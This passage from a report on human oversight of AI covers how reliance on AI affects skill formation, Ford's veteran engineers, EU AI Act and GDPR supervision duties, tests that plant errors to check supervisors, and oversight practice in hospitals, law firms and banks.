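The largest gap was on debugging, the skill a supervisor needs to find out why an AI's code is wrong. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference.

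The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The half of the AI users who sought explanations averaged about 69%, weighted by group size, which was roughly the same as people without AI. The other half averaged about 33%. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may have preferred to write their own code.

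The experiment lasted about an hour and the participants had no need to remember Trio afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of real work. The AI group did worse at every level of experience, but more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the study wasn't specifically about beginners. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they expect them to be worse for learning than a chat assistant because agents leave people even less to do.

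### Whether AI help has to harm learning

A newer experiment with 55 programming students suggests the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on their code and those without it 69%, but those without AI did better on both later quizzes. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI users. The recall gap isn't surprising if the AI wrote many of the lines, and recalling a line is different from understanding it.

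*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants and found no clear harm to learning on average. In exams that didn't allow AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a small gain. In exams that allowed AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher.

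The average may hide opposite effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial in which about 1,000 school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam they took on their own. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

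In another trial, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without AI. Those who had used it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

Most of these results fit the idea that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. Fan considers this plausible but unproven, because no trial has randomly assigned how much thinking people do. No one can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across whole professions, because AI companies have data on millions of conversations but not on what users can do without AI, and the experiments that measure this are small.

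### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford had a related problem, because its AI tools lacked what its experienced engineers knew. In June 2026 its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product.

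Experienced engineers had meanwhile left Ford. Jacobs explains in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that much of their knowledge came from earlier cars and nobody had written it down, so the data for training the tools didn't include it. For example, a list of requirements might state the load a bracket must bear, but not that a similar bracket cracked on an older truck after three winters.

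Over three years Ford added more than 350 experienced specialists. Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers and describes them as internal auditors with no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

Fortune (2026) reported that Ford had hired 350 people, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. But Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes a later Ford statement that it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Stan's (2026) *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* lists rehiring, new hiring and promotion. Ford hasn't said how many came by each route. Those it promoted had never left, so it must have brought back fewer than 350 engineers,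 contrary to the popular story that it replaced 350 with AI and then had to hire them back.

Ford also continues to use AI. Rosenholtz reports that it has 900 AI-powered cameras to detect defects, and Jacobs reports that it has added more than 100,000 AI-driven software tests.

Ford's quality did improve. In JD Power's (2026) survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, new owners reported 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before and the best result of any mass-market brand. The industry average fell from 192 to 175, so Ford's improvement was 24 problems per 100 vehicles larger than the industry's.

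The veterans probably deserve only part of the credit. In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader, and over the past few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior managers in these areas. It also involved suppliers earlier and set up a 40-person team to find software faults. Ford says its infotainment systems improved most and credits that improvement to better software, which may have had little to do with the veterans.

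A survey of the first 90 days can't show how well a car will last. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States in June 2026. Galhotra says recalls are a lagging indicator and expects them to fall. This is plausible because many recalls involve cars Ford designed before the changes.

The executives' account of why the tools failed is fairly credible, since they were admitting a mistake. But nobody has measured how much the returning engineers, the promotions and the other reforms each contributed to the improvement.

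### Where new experts will come from

Ford could find veterans because it and its suppliers had given those people decades of work to learn from. If AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners learn on, fewer people will get that experience.

This may have begun. Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), as early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer junior staff. AI may be the cause, but early adopters may also differ from other companies in ways that affect hiring. For instance, a software company that hired too many beginners after the pandemic would have cut back even without AI.

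Even a real shortage of beginners would take years to become a shortage of experts. Suppose a company has 20 senior engineers and one retires each year. Beginners need ten years to reach that level and half of them leave along the way, so the company has to hire two beginners a year to replace its retirees. If it hires none for five years, it will still have 20 senior engineers ten years after the hiring stopped, but only 15 five years later.

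The company could recruit from competitors instead, as Ford did from its suppliers. That works for one company, but not if every company stops training beginners. Each company has a reason to let others pay for training, so professional bodies or governments may need to share the cost.

Companies may need fewer senior people in ten years, or AI may help beginners learn faster. But a company that stops hiring beginners is relying on these outcomes long before it can know whether they will happen.

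### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. At the parts manufacturer, staff could answer every tenth complaint without the agent.

When the AI is useful, practising without it makes results worse. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 7.6 more patients per 100 with AI. If they did one in five colonoscopies without it, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients per 100. For scans, a hospital can avoid this problem by having the radiologist decide first and the AI check the result afterwards.

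Occasional practice may not be enough to maintain expertise. The Polish endoscopists still did about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after the tool arrived, but their detection rate fell. One reason could be that doctors who miss an adenoma usually don't find out, so they can't learn from the mistake. Bainbridge argued that people build working knowledge through use and feedback, which suggests that some practice should use cases with known answers.

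A simulator can provide those cases. For office work, it can be as simple as a set of old files without the AI's answers. Bainbridge thought that a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, for example by using rare faults that the instructor knows about but the trainee doesn't. An instructor could give the factory planner a schedule that the AI based on an outdated list of machines, without mentioning that anything is wrong.

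The same cases can show whether someone's skill is declining, which everyday results rarely can. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies by that person before the drop and another 820 after it. It could learn more from far fewer recorded cases if they were similar in difficulty and had known answers.

Rotation is another way to keep people in practice. Staff could spend some months supervising an AI and others doing the work themselves or teaching it. Ford's arrangement, in which veterans review designs and train younger engineers, has some of the same benefits. Like the operators who came in early, people returning from another job need time to catch up before they take responsibility. Rotation also requires enough staff to cover for people who are away.

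Beginners need a different arrangement because they have no skill to preserve yet. An employer can set up a beginner's AI assistant to give hints and ask for an attempt before it shows an answer. The mathematics trial did this by changing only the instructions and safeguards around the same model. But beginners can also get too little help. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect. A junior engineer who is stuck should eventually get a clear answer, then solve a similar problem alone.

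### Recording what experts know

Companies can also write down what experts know before they leave. The best time is when an expert overrides the AI, because the case is fresh and the expert has to justify the decision anyway. At the parts manufacturer, the employee who has dealt with customers for ten years could write a sentence about the promise that a salesperson made over the phone. Engineers could use the note to correct the agent, and a trainer could use it to teach a new colleague.

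Written knowledge has limits, however. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on those people to provide intelligence. Someone who reads about the cracked bracket learns to check that bracket, but not necessarily how to recognise the next weak part. Records also go out of date. Much of what an engineer knows about petrol engines, for example, won't help with batteries.

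Ford's veterans are teaching people as well as putting their knowledge into AI tools. If they only improved the tools, the company would eventually have nobody able to tell when the tools were wrong. The design reviews are valuable partly because younger engineers can watch a veteran question a design and learn what to look for.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth preserving. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a programming language's exact syntax will matter less as AI tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. They consider debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts more important for supervision.

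The Polish result may also matter less than it seems. In a hospital that uses AI in every colonoscopy, doctors' lower detection rate without AI harms patients only if the doctors also find fewer of the adenomas that the AI misses. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure that, but researchers could, by showing doctors recordings in which the AI had missed an adenoma.

Not everyone needs to keep the same level of skill either. Since competent Claude Code users got most of the benefit that experts did, a company might manage with many competent supervisors and a few experts for difficult cases. It would still have to give some of the competent supervisors enough difficult work to become the next experts.

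The expertise an organisation needs to keep also depends on how quickly people must take over. Bainbridge noted that a plant can shut down automatically if doing so is easy and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. A marketing team that loses its AI can work slowly for a week while people relearn what they have forgotten. A hospital's stroke team can't wait that long, so its radiologists must keep up their ability to read head scans without AI.

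When a company isn't sure whether it will need a skill, it should compare the consequences of keeping it unnecessarily with those of losing it and needing it later. Practice may take each person a few hours a month, but rebuilding the skill can take ten years if everyone who could teach it has retired.

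## What the law requires of human supervisors

EU law partly determines which skills a hospital or company's AI supervisors need. The AI Act sets minimum requirements for supervising systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI in products such as medical devices. Data protection law adds requirements for important automated decisions about people.

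The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under product safety law, such as the head CT tool. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, which deal with supervision.

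Some systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a hiring tool of a given type and model was lawfully on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that type and model only after a significant change in its design. An employer could therefore start using such a tool in 2029 without any duty under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

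Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises in *EU AI Act*. The parts manufacturer's complaints agent is probably not high-risk even without a reviewer, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply to it.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 mainly regulates how high-risk AI systems are designed. The provider must build a system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables supervisors to do five tasks. The European Commission's online text of the article mentions neither domain expertise nor AI expertise, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation of what each task takes in practice.

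| What the supervisor must be able to do | Knowledge this takes | What Article 14 leaves undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | AI expertise, plus domain expertise to tell a fault from an unusual case | How deep the understanding must be |
| Remain aware of automation bias | AI literacy | Whether awareness has to change what people do |
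| Interpret the output correctly | Both | What is correct when experts disagree |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Mostly domain expertise | When to do so |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Both | What counts as a safe state |

The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build a measure such as a stop button into the system, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans.

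The weakest item in Article 14 is the one on automation bias. The physicians in the Lahore trials had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. A provider's instructions could make supervisors aware of automation bias without making them any better at catching errors. The general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is stricter, but Article 14 doesn't define "effectively".

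Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than the total number of errors, so missing a bleed matters more than taking an unnecessary second look.

For products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit parts of Article 14 where product law already gives at least equivalent protection, but it can't limit the deployer's duties under Article 26 in this way.

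### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose such a system reports 100 matches, of which 10 are right. Each verifier confirms 90% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones. One verifier would confirm 9 right matches and 9 wrong ones. If two verifiers judge independently and both must agree, they would confirm about 8 right matches and 1 wrong one. Adding the second person prevents most of the false identifications, but about one more right match is missed. The benefit is smaller if the same lookalikes fool both verifiers.

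The word "separately" suggests that each person should examine the match, but leaves unclear whether the second person may know what the first decided. The rule also doesn't specify what the two must be competent in. Comparing faces is a skill of its own, and someone who understands how the system works may be bad at it.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match probably does the most harm in these areas.

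### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define these terms or specify whether the competence must be in the work itself or in AI.

Supervisors collectively need some domain expertise and some AI expertise to do what Article 14 describes. The deployer is free to organise its own staff, so a hospital could assign radiologists with some AI training, or radiologists together with an oversight specialist. Assigning only an oversight specialist would be hard to justify for the CT tool, because someone who can't read a scan has little basis for overriding the tool's result.

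Other parts of Article 26 call for AI expertise more clearly. Deployers must monitor how the system operates. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A radiologist reading one scan at a time can't tell whether images from a new scanner still meet that standard. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system, so somebody needs the power to switch it off.

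Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum may be too short to detect slow drift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed bleeds from 5% to 7%, a hospital would need about 2,200 scans with bleeds from before the change and another 2,200 from after it. Few hospitals would collect that many in six months.

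Article 26 requires human supervisors to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but not the supervisor's intentions. For example, the article doesn't expressly forbid a bank from paying supervisors by the number of loan decisions they clear per hour, which could encourage them to rush.

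The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26. Those guidelines could define competence more precisely. Until they do, a deployer has to decide for itself what competence means and be ready to defend that decision.

### How the AI literacy duty changed

Article 4 has applied to all providers and deployers, including the parts manufacturer, since 2 February 2025. Accounts of its amendment conflict, partly because some describe a proposal that didn't become law. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes that November 2025 proposal, which would have replaced the mandatory duty on companies. The final regulation kept the duty but weakened it.

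The European Union originally required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025). The new version requires measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, and adds that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

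Organisations must still take measures and consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. The regulation's stated reasons for the change are that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

The new wording may make little practical difference. Even under the old wording, companies didn't have to measure what their employees knew about AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*.

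Article 4 requires neither AI expertise nor domain expertise, and complying with it doesn't satisfy Article 26. Suppose a hospital offers a sensible course on its CT tool and a third of the radiologists fail the final test. The hospital has probably met its duty under Article 4, because it took measures to support their learning. But once Article 26 applies, the hospital can't assign anyone who failed the test to supervise the tool if the test covered knowledge they need for that job.

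### The EDPS on expertise, intentions and working conditions

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, goes into more detail than the Act. It draws on cases in which oversight failed, but it isn't a legal interpretation and doesn't bind companies.

The EDPS takes a middle position on expertise, which amounts to putting domain experts first and training them in the specific tool. It says supervisors need expertise in the field where the system requires it, as well as training from their employer. That training should cover how the system works, examples of its failures, what to do about the common ones, and which kind of error to watch for most. For tasks without a clear right answer, supervisors also need criteria for a good decision.

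The EDPS regards employers as partly responsible for whether human supervisors have good intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared people's tax and welfare records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. More training in welfare law or AI would probably have done little to change that.

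In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were no more likely to follow the recommendations when the AI was designed to be fair than when it wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Supervisors also need stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours and enough time for each case. They must be able to override the system without fear of punishment. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A deployer that treated its supervisors this way would struggle to show that it had given them the authority and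 support Article 26 requires.

### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law already applies, so for now it is often the more important limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. A decision isn't solely automated if a person is meaningfully involved. Without that involvement, the organisation has to rely on one of the article's exceptions and meet stricter transparency duties, as Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains.

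An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", according to EU guidelines quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A bank clerk who sees only a credit score and a button marked "confirm" would fail this test.

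The reviewer mostly needs domain expertise, because they have to judge the applicant's case. Knowledge of AI helps them decide how much weight to give the score, but the guidelines don't specifically require it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that a person be part of the decision process, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight. Someone who monitors an automated process and can step in may therefore protect people better than someone who approves every decision without thinking. That seems right, but the two laws differ less than this suggests, because regulators don't count unthinking approval as human involvement.

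Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more cautious. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It discourages review after the fact because some harm is hard to reverse. Correcting an insulin dose the next day, for example, may be too late. But if a caseworker has 20 seconds per application, validating each decision gives applicants little protection, and spending the time on fewer, doubtful cases might help them more.

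Regulators outside the EU use similar tests. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Discretion is a useful addition because a reviewer may have the authority to change a result but work under rules that determine when to use it.

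Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own data protection rules, likewise expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to overturn a recommendation. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why, and flagging those who routinely agree with it. Neither regulator specifies how much a reviewer should know about AI.

### Testing whether supervisors catch errors

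How often supervisors agree with an AI system is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether they catch the system's errors. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the other 5% were the ones that needed changing.

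Training records have the same weakness. A certificate shows that a radiologist attended a course, and perhaps passed a quiz, but not that they will notice a bleed the AI tool has missed.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the supervisor has had adequate training. Or researchers can measure whether supervisors detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

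Checklists take little effort and can reveal a missing stop button or an untrained supervisor. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a detailed one for hiring, with questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether they can correct a ranking. An employer could truthfully give a good answer to every question and still not know whether its recruiters ever notice a wrong ranking.

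AESIA suggests that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether supervisors catch them. In its example, an AI proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, so a doctor who rejects the dose but can't correct it fails the test.

For the CT tool, a hospital could proceed as follows:

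1. Radiologists who won't take the test choose 300 old scans for which the patient's actual condition is known.
2. An AI specialist prepares the tool's outputs so that 60 are wrong and 240 are right. The wrong ones should resemble the tool's real mistakes and include both missed bleeds and false alarms.
3. The radiologist being tested reads the scans on the usual screen, at the usual pace, without knowing how many outputs are wrong.
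4. The hospital counts the wrong outputs corrected and the right ones overturned, separately for each kind of error.

Suppose the radiologist corrects 45 of the 60 wrong outputs and overturns 12 of the 240 right ones. *H* is then 75% (95% confidence interval about 63% to 84%) and *F* is 5% (about 3% to 9%). On these estimates, review reduces total errors only if the tool is wrong in more than 6.25% of real cases.

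The AI Act sets no pass mark for such a test, so the hospital would have to set one and give missed bleeds more weight than false alarms, because Article 14 is about risk. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later justify whatever it did as the best possible option.

The test probably makes supervisors look better than they are. People pay more attention when they know someone is testing them, and they get more practice at finding errors when a fifth of the outputs are wrong than when 1% are. Reliance drills, which plant errors in live work, avoid much of this bias. The EDPS describes software for X-ray security screening that occasionally projects a fictional threat into the image and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments,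 because one in live use could lead to a real error. That is clearly sensible for insulin doses, but the risk is lower in X-ray screening because the software can reveal the fake threat immediately.

Some duties are hard to test even with planted errors. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that an AI can't satisfy all at once. A company could plant an obvious case, such as two identical job applications with different scores, to see whether the recruiter notices, but it would have to choose a definition of fairness before planting a borderline one.

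Such tests are also expensive. Designing them requires training in psychology or a similar field, the results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the answers aren't clear enough. That would save money, but it could miss an employer with excellent paperwork whose supervisors catch no errors, so regulators should also test some of the organisations that pass the checklist.

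Small deployers could share much of the cost. If the provider of the CT tool prepared one set of scans with planted errors, every hospital that bought the tool could use those scans and would only have to add cases from its own scanners and patients. But the provider shouldn't choose the errors alone, because it gains from a test that makes its tool look easy to supervise.

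## Roles and training in five sectors

The EU AI Act doesn't define what makes a supervisor competent, but some professions had rules for checking other people's work long before they used AI. Lawyers are responsible for what their assistants draft, and large banks employ people to challenge mathematical models. Hospitals, software companies and operators of driverless fleets are still working out how to divide responsibilities.

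### Hospitals

The clinician who uses a tool judges its individual outputs, which takes medical skill and knowledge of the tool's usual mistakes. A local group has to track results across patients. For the head CT tool, this group could be a senior radiologist, a data analyst and someone from the IT department who hears about new scanners before they arrive.

In the United States, much of the guidance for such groups comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians. They published their first guidance on 17 September, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The non-binding guidance covers deployment, governance and monitoring. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint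 Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, add that it includes reporting safety events and assessing risk and bias, and find it consistent with guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

According to guidance summarised in Digital Health Insights (2025), hospitals should train staff both to use specific tools and in general AI literacy. The tool-specific training probably helps staff catch more errors, since the physicians in Lahore were still vulnerable to flawed advice after a general course.

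In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. CHAI published accompanying playbooks on subjects such as oversight committees, risk assessments and suppliers. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that certification doesn't involve evaluating individual AI products or uses. A hospital could therefore be certified for good governance while using a CT tool that misses too many bleeds.

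The committee also needs staff. A hospital that uses 30 AI tools and spends two working days checking each one every three months would need 240 working days a year, slightly more than one full-time job, not counting time spent investigating problems. A small hospital could share an analyst with its neighbours, but its own clinicians would still have to judge which outputs were wrong.

When sepsis alerts surged in 2020, a doctor on one ward would have seen only a few more per shift, but someone counting across the whole hospital could see the jump.

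### Law firms

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for everything in it, even if another person or an AI tool drafted it. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most US states have adapted, applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. In this report's terms, they need domain expertise plus AI literacy.

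The ABA lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants an AI to summarise hundreds of contracts can first compare a few of its summaries with the originals. If those are accurate, the lawyer may not need to reread the rest. This is sensible, but a small test can miss a significant error rate. If the lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

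Partners and managers must also set policies on AI and make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained in the tools they use, including the risks. The opinion is only advisory, and state authorities and courts enforce their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring verification in filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

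Many people still don't check AI output. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

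The total therefore grew by about five cases a day. Some of that growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin found later, and from judges looking harder. The database includes people who represent themselves in court, whom Stanford CIS left out of an analysis of American lawyers' filings, and it omits invented citations that nobody noticed. So the count doesn't measure how many lawyers fail to check their work.

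Specialised tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. Legal research systems that look up documents before writing an answer hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites. Newer versions may do better, but even a low rate adds up over a long document. If each citation in a 20-citation brief has a 1% chance of being invented, about 18% of such briefs will contain at least one invented citation.

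Checking whether a case exists takes almost no legal expertise, and a trainee with access to a database can do it in a minute. These lawyers presumably knew how to look up a case, so neither more legal training nor an AI specialist would have helped them much. They needed a step in the process that nobody could skip. For instance, a firm could refuse to file a brief until someone other than its author has opened every cited case and initialled the list.

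Such a list would not reveal a real case that doesn't support the argument, or an important precedent that the draft leaves out. Finding those errors requires an experienced lawyer. If firms spend all their supervision time on the simple check, they will miss the harder errors.

### Banks

The oldest working example of AI specialists as supervisors is in large banks. Their model validators test models that other people built, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, but don't make loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and issued guidance on validation in 2000.

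The best-known statement of the idea is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. These correspond closely to three of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues later set out for human oversight. The right incentives give a validator fitting intentions, competence provides epistemic access, and influence is a form of causal power. Banks could support the incentives by separating validators from developers and tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The evidence of influence was a record of cases in which the bank had changed a model because of a validator's findings.

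Validators, the classic AI specialists, needed strong technical skills for complex models but also had to know the line of business well. Someone testing a model of credit card debt should know, for example, that customers who are about to switch banks may stop using their cards for reasons unrelated to money trouble.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a bank can't leave this work to the model's users. Users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and they tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own results. For example, loan officers who earn a bonus for each new loan will complain if a model rejects good customers, but may keep quiet if it accepts bad ones. This is a better argument for independent specialists than the claim that domain experts don't understand AI, because it applies even to loan officers who understand the model perfectly.

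Validation meant examining the model's design and data, monitoring it in use, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. That comparison can expose a bad model even if the validator doesn't know why it failed. Suppose a model estimates the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the validator expects two or three larger losses. If there are ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a correct model would produce that many in a year less than once in a thousand years of trading.

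Banks also had to record when users overrode a model, and why. If users overrode it often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. A hospital could use the same rule. If radiologists are usually right when they overrule the CT tool on patients who have just had surgery, the hospital should ask the provider to fix the tool instead of relying on radiologists to correct it each time.

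This arrangement suits banks because a credit model answers one narrow question with a number, and the bank eventually learns whether the borrower paid. Validators can work out *p*, the model's error rate, at least for the people who got a loan. This is much harder for a chatbot that answers any question a customer asks.

Even so, effective challenge can fail. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, when SR 11-7 was already in force. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that reviewers had approved a new risk model after limited testing and under pressure from the unit that wanted to use it. One of the spreadsheets behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the positions look less risky. The bank had reviewers in the right roles, but they lacked sufficient independence and time.

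#### What replaced SR 11-7

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. But it is looser in several ways:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
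| Validators' knowledge | Technical expertise and familiarity with the business line | Technical knowledge and modelling expertise |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Users' overrides | Banks should analyse them | Not mentioned under monitoring |
| Main audience | Banks in general, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

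The regulators also say that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Dropping business knowledge from the description of validators seems a mistake, even though the guidance elsewhere encourages developers to consult users. A validator who knows only statistics can confirm that a model has become less accurate but may not notice that the bank has begun lending to a new kind of customer.

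The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of these systems. On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI and creates no new requirements for banks.

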